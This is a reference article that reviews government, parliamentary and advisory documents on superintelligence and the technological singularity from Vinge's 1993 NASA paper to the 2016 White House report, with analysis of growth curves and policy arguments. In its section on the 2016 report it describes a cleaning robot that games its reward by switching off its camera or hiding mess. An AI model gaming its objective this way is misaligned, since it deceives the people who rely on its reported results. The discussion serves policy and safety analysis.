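# Official government assessments of superintelligence and the technological singularity

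## What counts as an official assessment

Since the early 1990s, governments, parliaments and their advisory bodies have published documents about machines far more intelligent than people, and about the possibility that such machines could make technological change impossible for anyone to follow or steer. Some of these documents conclude that this scenario should not drive policy. Others treat it as an uncertain risk that governments should monitor and prepare for, or as a strategic advantage for the first country to build such machines.

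A government's view of superintelligence or the singularity is harder to determine than it looks. Officials use the terms loosely, so two of them can mean different events by the same word. Official documents also vary in authority, and readers can learn very little from a government crest on the cover about who agreed to the text.

### The ideas under assessment

Worry about machines cleverer than their makers is about as old as the computer. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traced it to a warning that Alan Turing gave in 1951: even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, say by cutting the power at strategic moments, they should "feel greatly humbled" as a species. The argument behind most later discussion came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In outline, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned like this:

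1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is then the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

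The first three steps follow almost entirely from the definition, since a machine that beats everybody at everything also beats engineers at engineering. The fourth is riskier because the explosion comes only if the gains from each round of design do not shrink too fast, though Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" come. If each gain is half the one before, every machine is better than the last, but the total improvement never exceeds twice the first gain. The argument also includes no timescale. If each new design takes ten years to build and test, the result is steady progress of a fairly familiar kind.

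Somebody also has to build the first machine. Good thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century, but he had no proof, and it did not happen.

Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, although people now usually cite the argument as a reason for caution. He mentioned the danger in only one conditional clause, about docility. Both the "risk" view and the "prize" view have roots in this article.

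Superintelligence, the usual term today in place of Good's, means a machine intelligence that exceeds human abilities in almost all important cognitive tasks. Good's definition required it to exceed them in all such tasks, and by a wide margin. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, meaning AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Older US government papers call it "General AI". An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because each system helps to build a more capable one. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement, would drive it. The technological singularity is a predicted point after which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, is too fast or too strange to foresee.

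AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, while an intelligence explosion is a process and the singularity is a limit on what anyone can predict. One can happen without the others. AGI might stay near the human level for a long time, and superintelligence might come from decades of ordinary research by people, without an intelligence explosion. So an official can dismiss the singularity as science fiction and still expect AGI within ten years.

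Official papers still often merge these ideas, which matters for policy. A labour ministry has reason to care about AGI even without an intelligence explosion, whereas an explosion would leave a government very little time to react. Terms can also change meaning. Since 29 September 2026, the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all artificial intelligence, whatever its capability.

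### Levels of endorsement

An institution can stand behind a statement to very different degrees. The table runs from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Form | What it commits the institution to |
|---|---|
| Hosting or sponsoring an event | The topic deserves a room and an audience. The speakers' opinions remain their own. |
| Commissioned study | The question deserves public money or attention. Outside authors write the answer, often under a disclaimer. |
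| Staff or single-member paper | One official, research office or legislator puts this forward. Colleagues have not agreed to it. |
| Advisory body's report | The appointed advisers agree on this advice, which the government may ignore. |
| Parliamentary committee's report | The committee, or its majority, accepts these findings. Neither the full chamber nor the executive has to. |
| Stated government position | The executive itself holds this view and has to answer for it, until it changes its mind. |
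| Law or order | Officials, and often firms and citizens, must act on it for as long as it stays in force. |

The order reflects commitment, not quality. A commissioned study may draw on months of interviews, while a minister's statement may draw on one briefing note. Even a law does not necessarily mean that legislators think the event is likely, since they routinely order preparations for floods that most of them never expect to see.

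Most confusion arises in the upper half of the table, where the institution's name is on the cover but the institution has not endorsed the contents. The 2007 congressional study of nanotechnology, for instance, bears the name of Congress, but a reader has to work out how much of Congress supported it. Government money or help is an even weaker sign of endorsement. Flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces a note in which Good thanked a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the US Defense Department, but that help does not make his paper a defence assessment.

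### Vinge at NASA

The best-known case of mistaken endorsement concerns Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the paper that did most to spread the word "singularity". Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, had first used the term in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the 1993 paper, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

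Before Vinge used the word, Stanislaw Ulam had reported a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In his paper in NASA's conference volume *Vision-21* (1993), Vinge commented that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress that kept accelerating, while he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. He saw several routes to superhuman intellect besides AI, including large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that would be different in quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed might live through a thousand years without arriving at one human insight.

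Vinge wrote the paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center in Ohio and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. NASA printed it in the proceedings that December and sent the volume to depository libraries on microfiche. NASA therefore published Vinge's prediction that the human era would end soon after about 2023, but did not make the prediction itself.

Vision-21, which Marc Millis of NASA Lewis described in his opening remarks as a volunteer group, organised the symposium. The organisers wrote in the foreword that they wanted to bring together people interested in "speculative far-term concepts". Millis explained that organisations judge future projects on firm information, and that a mere vision needs "a less rigorous environment" before it can supply any. The organisers set out to suspend the agency's normal judgement for two days, which is close to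 the opposite of making an assessment.

The series in which the proceedings appeared supports the same conclusion. The cover labels them "NASA Conference Publication 10129". In *Requirements for Documentation, Approval, and Dissemination of NASA Scientific and Technical Information*, NASA (2005) defines a Conference Publication as a collection of papers from meetings that the agency sponsors or cosponsors. Findings by outside contractors and grantees go in a Contractor Report, and results of NASA's own programmes go in a Technical Publication, the agency's counterpart to a peer-reviewed paper. The rules do not cover policy directives. The rules date from twelve years after Vinge's talk, but the label on the cover is consistent with them.

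The volume that includes Vinge's paper also contains a proposal to organise for the eventual colonisation of the Milky Way and a paper on "utility fog", billed as a universal physical substance. NASA did not commit itself to settling the galaxy by printing that proposal, and printing Vinge's paper did not make the singularity a NASA position.

The participants also did not settle on a shared view of Vinge's claim. The notes of his workshop are about software for sculptors and public access to the internet. In the panel discussion, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself, a step on which Good's argument depends. Vinge replied that the word "design" might have to be weakened. He said engineers could set up tools that generate partial solutions, keep whatever works, and never fully understand the result. Carol Stoker,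 a Mars researcher and the only panellist who worked for NASA, was uneasy. If people were going to build machines that put them out of business, she asked, "is that where we want to be?"

Vinge's invitation does count as endorsement, at the lowest level in the table. The organisers invited him as one of four keynote speakers, and they would not have done so if they had thought his idea worthless. He did not come through the call for papers that Schilling (1992), *Announcement and CFP: Vision-21 Symposium*, had posted from NASA Lewis in November 1992. NASA also required, by 2005 at least, a technical review of scientific papers before it published them, but it is not established whether anyone at Lewis reviewed Vinge's paper in that way in 1993. Such a review could have caught a wrong figure for computing power, but it could hardly have certified a thirty-year forecast about the fate of humanity,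 and clearing a paper for release does not mean adopting its conclusion.

One bibliographic record of Vinge's paper ends with "1993. NASA." In the record's underlying format, that field names the conference's sponsor, but a reader who sees only the printed reference will naturally take NASA for the source of the claim. NASA catalogues the proceedings as a work of the US government, but Vinge put a copyright notice in his own name on the copy at his university's website. That suggests he wrote as an outside author, because a federal employee who writes a paper as part of the job has no US copyright in it.

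### Three questions for every document

Whether a paper on this subject counts as an official assessment depends first on whose views it presents. Vinge was a professor speaking as an agency's guest.

The second question is what evidence the assessment rests on. Vinge relied mostly on computer hardware, which had improved along what he called "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. To show how far hardware still had to go, he cited a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines, where most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that it would match the human brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case Vinge reckoned the shortfall could be as much as a factor of ten billion.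 He conceded that the singularity might then never come, because engineers would fail to automate the design work and hardware would level off. He said he had "only analogies" for what would follow a singularity, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. His argument rests on one trend and one comparison, and he was candid about its weak points. It should be given no more weight than that evidence supports, whichever agency publishes it.

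The third question, which readers skip most often, is what follows for policy. A government can prepare for an event it thinks unlikely. Vinge, by contrast, thought the singularity close and possibly fatal but proposed almost nothing for a public body to do, apart from urging researchers to take networks and human-computer interfaces more seriously as a route to greater intelligence. He held that governments could not stop the singularity even if all of them were "in deadly fear of it", because each advance offered such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only hand it to somebody else.

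## Nanotechnology and the singularity, 2001 to 2007

The singularity reached the papers of the US Congress through nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 100,000 nanometres wide. Some forecasters expected work at this scale to yield far denser computers and probes small enough to record how a living brain works. Together these looked like a route to superintelligence. The US government was already funding the early stages of this work through the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates research across federal agencies.

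In December 2001, technology leaders from government, universities and industry met for a workshop on "converging technologies". Mihail Roco, senior adviser for nanotechnology at the National Science Foundation (NSF), co-edited the workshop's report. The technology news site CNET wrote in 2002 that the report's main themes included expanding human cognition, improving health and strengthening national security. Some critics doubted that these promises could ever be fulfilled, and others feared that supersmart robots might do more harm than good.

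The workshop report was not binding. Roco was important because until shortly before 2007 he also chaired the committee in which federal agencies coordinated their nanotechnology work, and because a congressional economist later took his timetable for the field and added the singularity at the end.

### The hearing of 9 April 2003

The House Committee on Science held a hearing on nanotechnology and society in April 2003. Members were considering a bill that would authorise up to $350 million for research at the National Science Foundation, according to the foundation's summary, *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). The official transcript, the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), opens with a background paper that explains why the subject had become sensitive. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at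 the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had warned in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. The committee's staff noted that many experts dismissed this as science fiction, but that it had started a debate.

Ray Kurzweil, who had invented a reading machine for the blind and later took up forecasting, spoke first. Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, argued that the capability of information technologies at a given price doubles about once a year. In his account, any single technique, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, eventually levels off, but engineers then move to another and overall growth continues. He counted four computing techniques before the chip and expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to be the sixth. He said that computers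 would have more capacity than the human brain in the 2020s, and that machine intelligence would vastly exceed biological intelligence well before 2050.

The argument is weakest in assuming that engineers will keep finding a new technique to replace the old one. They had done so four times, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee a fifth or sixth. Computing capacity is also not the same as intelligence, so Kurzweil needed a second forecast, that researchers would work out the brain's "software" by scanning it in detail.

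Kurzweil told members in writing to expect about twenty thousand years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of 2003. This follows from his assumption that the rate doubles every decade. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years, while smooth doubling gives about 14,800. The unit is doubtful because he measured the rate in "paradigm shifts", meaning fundamental changes of approach, and nobody can count those without first deciding which changes are fundamental.

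Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, attacked the idea that any of this was inevitable. He considered the word a promoter's ploy to tell citizens that they have arrived too late to have a say. As counterexamples, he cited nuclear power, which lost public support in the United States once its costs and waste problem became known, and genetically modified food, which European countries were refusing to buy. He asked Congress to set up small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen like juries, to hear evidence and advise on nanotechnology. The House included a version of this proposal in the bill it passed on 7 May, as Winner reported in his blog post *Citizens panels and the nanotechnology bill in Congress* (2003). In a post the day after the hearing, Winner (2003) wrote that he was the only witness to question the basic case for funding the field ahead of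 other national needs.

Winner and Kurzweil were partly addressing different questions. Winner's cases show that a public can stop a particular product. Kurzweil was talking about hundreds of small advances, each useful in its own right, and a boycott of American maize has little bearing on those. But his argument rules out only a general ban, which he thought would require a totalitarian state and drive the work underground. It still allows a good deal of steering, and he supported spending 3 to 5 per cent of the research budget on ethical, legal and social questions.

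Then Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, raised superintelligence directly. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" and wondered whether the next kind would be humanity's child or its competitor. With his time up, he asked each witness how many years it would take any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence that surpassed any known human's. He added that they should pick a number too large for anyone to hold them to, since "we will forget your answer in less than a decade".

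Kurzweil said 26 years. Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University in Texas, said 45. Winner said he hoped it would never happen. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that educates the public about nanotechnology, said 25 to 30, and was surprised that the question had come up. These estimates put the event between 2028 and 2048. They are very weak evidence, because the witnesses had seconds to answer, two of the four were known for long-range forecasts, and the questioner had more or less invited careless answers.

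The NSF's summary also changed Sherman's question slightly. He had asked about new intelligence of any sort, including people altered by genetic engineering, but the summary presented the answers as estimates of how long it would take artificial intelligence to surpass human intelligence.

Colvin and Peterson disagreed about whether such remote possibilities deserved official attention yet. Colvin pointed out that people were already putting nanoparticles on their skin in sunscreen, with hardly any safety data, while none of the NNI's technical goals involved self-replicating machines. She wanted the limited money for studying social effects spent on the particles. Peterson agreed that research on the particles needed more money, but said fear of the long-term technology was already making people afraid of near-term nanotechnology, so ignoring it would protect nobody. She wanted a group of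 unbiased physicists to hear the technical arguments of both proponents and critics of molecular manufacturing, which means building products molecule by molecule.

Peterson's proposal answers much of Colvin's complaint, since a feasibility review costs little and might settle the matter early. Such a review would work less well for superintelligence. Physicists can check whether a proposed machine breaks a law of nature, but there is no comparable theory for predicting whether a line of research will lead to a mind. Peterson also observed that a forecast of the world thirty years ahead may be wrong if it sounds like science fiction, and is certainly wrong if it does not. This is a fair warning against ridiculing such forecasts, but it does not help anyone choose among them.

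### Machine intelligence in the statute

Superintelligence entered American law later that year, when Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. A clause now in *15 USC 7501* requires the national programme to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The committee staff's summary of the bill for the April hearing refers only to "societal and ethical concerns". Sherman's question may have prompted the more specific wording, but nothing in the hearing proves it.

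In this clause, Congress said that officials should consider superhuman machines while spending money on materials and chips, but it did not forecast that such machines would be built. Still, it mentioned them in a statute in 2003, when many experts were dismissing the related idea of intelligent nanorobots as fiction.

Congress also ordered a one-time study from the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, as part of the academies' first three-yearly review of the NNI. According to the academies' reprint of the order, the study was to assess whether the responsible development of nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies. The topics included self-replicating machines, encryption, the enhancement of human intelligence and the development of artificial intelligence.

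### The study of March 2007

*Nanotechnology: The Future is Coming Sooner Than You Think* (2007) is a twenty-page study that discusses the singularity under the letterhead of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. The committee draws its members from both parties and both chambers, but the only legislator named on the cover is Jim Saxton, a New Jersey Republican and the ranking member, meaning the senior member from the minority party. The only name at the end is that of Joseph Kennedy, senior economist. The text records no vote or agreement by any other member. It is a staff or single-member paper, and neither the committee nor Congress adopted its views.

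Some readers soon overlooked this. The legal blog Technology Law Source called the paper a new "committee paper" that month. A writer who signed as Christine on the Foresight Institute's website was more careful, naming Kennedy as the apparent author and Saxton as the sponsor. She also noticed "the Republican angle" in the closing pages, where Kennedy warned policymakers against thinking that a political process could guide the future better than the market.

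Kennedy took four generations of nanotechnology products from Roco and added "a possible fifth".

| Stage | Dates | Examples in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Passive nanostructures | 2000–2005 | Transparent sunscreen, stiffer tennis rackets |
| Active nanostructures | 2005–2010 | Particles that find cancer cells and release a drug |
| Systems of nanosystems | 2010–2015 | Batteries that viruses assemble, "smart dust" that detects people |
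| Molecular nanosystems | 2015–2020 | Devices that roam the body and repair DNA |
| The Singularity | 2020 and beyond | Products that today seem like science fiction |

For the first four stages, Kennedy relied on an official who had helped to run the programme and who wrote about it in engineering journals. For the fifth, he cited Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but gave it the same kind of heading and date as the others. A reader who trusts the timetable is therefore likely to trust the fifth stage more than its source warrants.

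Even the date in the heading is odd. Kennedy mentioned on his first page that some futurists expect life to become radically different around the middle of the century, but the heading four pages later gives 2020, which is simply the year Roco's timetable ends.

Kennedy listed three assumptions behind predictions of a singularity:

1. Demand for goods and competition between firms will keep pushing technology forward.
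2. Artificial intelligence will reach a point where computers speed up scientific discovery and make discoveries too complex for people.
3. Technology can solve most of today's problems, including scarcity, ill health and environmental damage, and if people cannot find the solutions, their computers will.

The second assumption is a milder form of Good's intelligence explosion, and the case for a singularity depends almost entirely on it, since competition alone has driven technology for centuries without producing one. The third assumption is unnecessary, because change could become too fast to follow even if people stayed poor and ill. It is part of the belief that a singularity would be pleasant. Good's argument also requires that the gains not shrink too fast, a condition Kennedy left out.

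Kennedy took no position on the singularity, writing that nanotechnology would matter enormously whether or not "one believes in the Singularity". He thought science would continue to exceed expectations for some time, but that daily life would change much more slowly. New discoveries take years to become products, especially when nobody knows whether a market exists. People and institutions also resist change, and new technology often brings benefits only after an expensive reorganisation. He noted that firms took over a decade to go from replacing office typewriters to rebuilding their supply chains around the internet.

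These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary life would be unrecognisable soon after 2020, but weaker reasons to doubt the singularity itself. Customers who are slow to adopt a product delay its spread, but they would delay a laboratory in which machines design better machines only to the extent that the laboratory needs their money.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Kennedy explained the singularity with the false mathematical claim that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where "the growth rate becomes almost infinite".

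In exponential growth, a quantity x grows in proportion to its own size, dx/dt = r·x. The solution is x = x0·e^(rt), where x0 is the starting value and r is the growth rate. At any date t, both x and its speed of growth, r·x0·e^(rt), are finite. The percentage growth rate stays constant. The curve also has no special point, because it looks the same from year 50 as from year 0 once the vertical axis is rescaled.

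A curve that does run off to infinity needs stronger feedback. The simplest case is dx/dt = k·x², where growth depends on the square of the quantity. Dividing by x² and integrating gives 1/x = 1/x0 − k·t, and therefore

x = x0 / (1 − k·x0·t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x0), and x has no finite value there. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. With x0 = 1 and k = 0.05 a year, x diverges at year 20, when a quantity growing exponentially at 5 per cent from the same start has reached only 2.72.

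In his testimony, Kurzweil described a third possibility, "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. In the table, all three start at 1 and initially grow by 5 per cent a year. In the middle column, the growth rate doubles every ten years.

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
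| 15 | 2.12 | 3.74 | 4.00 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 7.18 | 20.00 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 8.71 | no finite value |

So even the double exponential never becomes infinite. For about fifteen years it is hard to distinguish from the hyperbolic curve, and at year 10 it is slightly higher. An official with ordinary, noisy data in year 15 could not tell from the trend alone whether a singularity was five years away or would never come.

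On a more charitable reading, Kennedy's "almost infinite" may have meant only very fast by the standards of 2007. Exponential growth does eventually become that fast, but what counts as very fast is subjective, so the mathematics alone can't date it.

His second assumption could have fixed the argument. If better machines raise the percentage rate of progress in proportion to their own ability, the square appears in the equation and the growth is hyperbolic. A chart of past exponential growth does not show whether research behaves like that. In any case, no physical quantity becomes infinite. Shortages of energy, materials or time for experiments would slow the growth before year 20, and the equation does not describe what happens next.

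### The timetable after 2007

The first dated stage had already ended when the study came out, so only the later ones are forecasts. The second stage arrived at least in part. PCAST, the council of science advisers to the US president, has since listed mRNA vaccines among the benefits of nanotechnology. These vaccines use tiny fatty capsules to carry their contents into a cell and release them there, which is close to what Kennedy described. But the public first received them at the end of 2020, ten years after the stage was supposed to end.

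The third stage has mostly stayed in the laboratory. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, written after the Act's funding provisions ran out in 2008, still placed the field at an early stage and said commercial returns could be years away for many uses. A National Academies review, commissioned by the White House in 2019, noted that fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules, "have yet to find a major application".

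Kennedy's fourth stage called for single products, built up from molecules, that generate their own power, process information, communicate and move. Nobody was selling DNA-repairing devices of that kind in 2020, and nobody is now. He might have expected this, since he estimated that discoveries take ten to twelve years to become products. Products for 2015 to 2020 therefore needed their founding discoveries between 2003 and 2010, and in 2007 he could report only that the first scientific foundations were "starting to emerge".

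Nanotechnology has succeeded in less dramatic ways, and PCAST also credits it with advances in microelectronics. The predicted order of the stages has proved less accurate than the predicted dates. Machine intelligence has improved enormously since 2007 without molecular machines or the detailed brain scan that Kurzweil was counting on.

### Superior machines as a policy question

Kennedy's paper, which appeared under a congressional committee's name, covers the danger of superintelligence in one paragraph, as the last of three fears he took from Joy's article. Joy worried that an intelligence superior to ours might not act solely in our interest. Kennedy replied that Joy was far more likely to be right about where technology was heading than about its evil effects.

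He based this on history, arguing that the benefits of technology have vastly outweighed its dangers and that societies have eventually found ways to manage even the worst of them. Elsewhere he added that a product which causes serious harm soon attracts attention, so regulators can remove it fairly quickly. That holds for a sunscreen, but it assumes that people can notice the mistake and reverse it. Joy was asking whether they could do so with a machine more intelligent than themselves. Winner had suggested a better test four years earlier, when he told the House committee that a technology is superior if the consequences of using it are reversible.

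Kennedy also argued that society could hardly avoid the danger without giving up all the benefits of greater automation. For nanoparticles, however, he supported measures short of a ban. He wanted products containing them to be labeled and companies to disclose their safety test results to the Food and Drug Administration. He thought research on health and environmental effects was worth $50 million to $200 million a year, compared with the roughly $35 million that the NNI then claimed to spend. He cited the academies' 2006 review of the NNI four times, on health research and coordination between agencies, but never on artificial intelligence. He also reported "relatively little serious debate among policymakers" about long-term threats to humanity's existence, but did not recommend any steps to start such a debate.

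## The White House report of 2016 and its successors

Nine years after Kennedy's paper, the White House took its own position on fears of superintelligence in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016. The report covers subjects from self-driving cars to the software that some judges use in sentencing, and about a page of it concerns machines more intelligent than people. It concludes that worries about such machines "should have little impact on current policy".

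By 2016 officials were paying attention to AI in its own right, not just in connection with nanotechnology. In a well-known image-recognition contest, the best program's error rate had fallen from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, below the human rate of about 5 per cent. Much of the excitement came from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on huge collections of examples. The pace of progress had surprised experts, and some prominent industrialists had begun to warn publicly about superintelligence.

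### How the report was made

The Council is the main body through which the US executive branch coordinates science and technology policy. Its subcommittee on machine learning and AI, formed in May 2016, had members from twenty departments and agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, and from seven offices within the Executive Office of the President.

Between 24 May and 7 July, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held five public workshops with universities and other partners, in Seattle; Washington, D.C.; Palo Alto; Pittsburgh; and New York. More than 2,000 people attended. The Pittsburgh workshop was about safety and control. OSTP also asked the public for written comments and had received 161 when the request closed on 22 July.

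The subcommittee then wrote the report, and the Council's Committee on Technology reviewed it and agreed with its contents. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed the covering letter.

The report therefore states a government position and has far more authority than Vinge's talk or Kennedy's paper. However, that position concerned what to worry about and did not require anyone to act. The administration that held it left office about three months later.

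### The twenty-year forecast

In the covering letter, Holdren and Smith considered it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people in broadly applicable intelligence in the next twenty years, though they expected machines to overtake people at more and more individual tasks. In the main text, the committee agreed with private-sector experts that General AI, its term for AGI, would not arrive "for at least decades".

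The committee based its reasoning on the "broad chasm" it saw between General AI and Narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, such as translation or playing Go. Each narrow problem seemed to need its own methods, and engineers had tried for decades, with little success, to extend good solutions for one problem to the others. The committee also pointed to a long history of over-optimism about AI. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

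Other evidence in the same document fits the forecast less well. In a footnote, the committee said expert estimates for the arrival of AGI ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and 2030 is six years before the twenty-year window ends. The committee also cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought human-level General AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040.

If such a respondent gave exactly even odds for 2040 and assumed the same chance of success every year from 2016, the probability that General AI has still not arrived after t years is 0.5^(t/24). After 20 years that is 0.56, which leaves roughly a 44 per cent chance of arrival by 2036. If the yearly chance instead starts at zero and rises steadily, the figure is about 38 per cent, so arrival by 2036 is not "very unlikely" under either assumption.

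The committee must therefore have given the survey little weight. It called the respondents' predictions highly uncertain and cited a review of 95 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, most of which had put General AI within the next twenty years. Anyone who said between 1950 and 1996 that General AI was more than twenty years away would have been right, although that record can't show how long such predictions will stay right. The committee also cited a review of technology forecasts in general, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. This finding counts against confident twenty-year forecasts that General AI will or won't arrive, including the committee's own.

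The committee wrote in a footnote that it is "far from certain" that an intelligence explosion is likely, "or even possible". It considered gradual improvement equally plausible, even after machine intelligence passed the human level. The committee was therefore doubting only the speed of progress, since gradual improvement would also lead to superintelligence.

### The same-policies argument

The committee also argued that in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund some research on longer-term capabilities.

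This argument is clever because an option that is best in every possible case, which decision theorists call a dominant option, is the right choice whatever the probabilities are. If the committee was right, officials could choose what to do without first settling when AGI would come or whether it would be dangerous.

Its best evidence was a paper called "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose first author, Dario Amodei, had spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop. The paper uses a cleaning robot as its example. If a designer rewards the robot for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera or cover the mess with something it can't see through. Researchers would want to solve that problem for an ordinary household product, and far more urgently for a machine better than they are at finding loopholes. They would have to start with the same work in both cases.

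The argument looks different when other policies are considered. The committee supported the first three policies in the table below. The other three are hard to justify unless the fears have some basis.

| Policy | If the fears are unfounded | If the fears are justified |
|---|---|---|
| Better computer security | Worth doing, because of ordinary crime and spying | Worth doing |
| Research on AI safety | Worth doing, because unsafe products fail | Worth doing on a much larger scale |
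| Monitoring progress | Cheap and useful | Essential |
| Compulsory reports from developers | Mostly paperwork, with some danger to trade secrets | The surest source of early warning |
| Power to halt training | Delays useful products, and officials could abuse it | Possibly the last chance to prevent a disaster |
| International limits | Countries give up benefits for nothing | Needed, because one country's restraint does not bind the rest |

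The argument therefore needs a further assumption, that the government can safely put off the lower three. Let p be the probability that the fears are justified, L the loss if they are, and C the cost of adopting a policy now. Let r be the share of the loss that the government prevents by adopting the policy now instead of waiting for clearer evidence. Adopting it now is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C.

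With invented figures of p = 2 per cent, L = 1,000 and C = 5, the left side is 10 if acting early prevents half the loss. The government should then act, even though it is 98 per cent sure that the money will be wasted. If acting early prevents only a tenth of the loss, the left side is 2 and the government should wait. A low probability therefore does not settle the matter. Much also depends on r, which depends on whether the warning comes early enough. A government that will get three years' notice may safely wait if it needs a reporting rule that takes one year to pass, but not if it needs a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate.

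President Obama stated this assumption openly in an interview with *Wired*. According to MIT News, he spoke at the White House with Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, and the magazine published the conversation online on the day of the report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control, quoted his remarks in a post titled *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Obama thought General AI was "still a reasonably long way away", and he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show it was approaching. If it took three decades, or five, he thought later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

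To give the government warning of advances in AI, the committee recommended that its subcommittee track milestones and report on them to senior officials, that the government watch for the same milestones abroad, and that industry keep the government informed of its progress, including the likelihood of reaching a milestone soon. At the time, academics and companies published most basic research in AI, but the committee wrote that monitoring might become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

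I think the argument has a gap. Monitoring is on the list of policies that make sense in either case, and the government can postpone the rest only if monitoring works. But if firms stop volunteering information, officials will have to compel it, and compulsory reporting is hard to justify unless the fears have some substance. Without the firms' information, a government could lack the evidence it needs to justify compulsory reporting.

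In 2016, however, the argument was reasonable as practical advice. Officials had no obvious training run to halt, and nobody could have drafted a sensible treaty on systems whose design was unknown. The committee also limited its claim to the "near-to-medium term", though it did not indicate when that term would end.

People's policies diverge more as they take AGI more seriously. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has published work from both sides. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (CNAS, 2025) argued that the term has no clear definition and is irrelevant to the core questions of national AI policy. That is a fair objection to making any rule depend on whether AGI has arrived. A later study (CNAS, 2026) assumed, without claiming to predict it, that AGI is imminent or already exists. Its recommendations included programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society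 at home and abroad. An official who thought AGI was decades away would be unlikely to fund such programmes this year.

### Replies to the report

The 161 comments already differed widely. MIRI published a selection on safety and long-term outcomes, which presumably over-represents people with strong opinions on superintelligence. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines can become sentient. These fears don't require sentience, since the cleaning robot can hide a mess without feeling anything. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, argued more convincingly that nobody had quantified the risk, so officials should not speak as if it were known. On the other side, Manuel Beltran of the aircraft maker Boeing thought AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

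Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, came closest to the committee's position. He reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but he still wanted the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering. The committee recommended that professionals develop such a discipline. Smith also suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could keep control.

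Andrew Critch of MIRI questioned whether ordinary engineering was enough. Machine-learning researchers often build something and see what happens, which works well as long as they can recover from a failure. Critch wanted them to think more like security specialists, who look for ways to break their own systems, and to develop a theory that could predict how a superintelligent machine would behave before anyone switched it on, even for testing. The committee relayed different advice from Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, who said the best protection at the time was to list the bad outcomes and test for each. This approach is sensible for a program that captions photographs, but it would be much less reassuring for a machine that could think of outcomes missing from the list.

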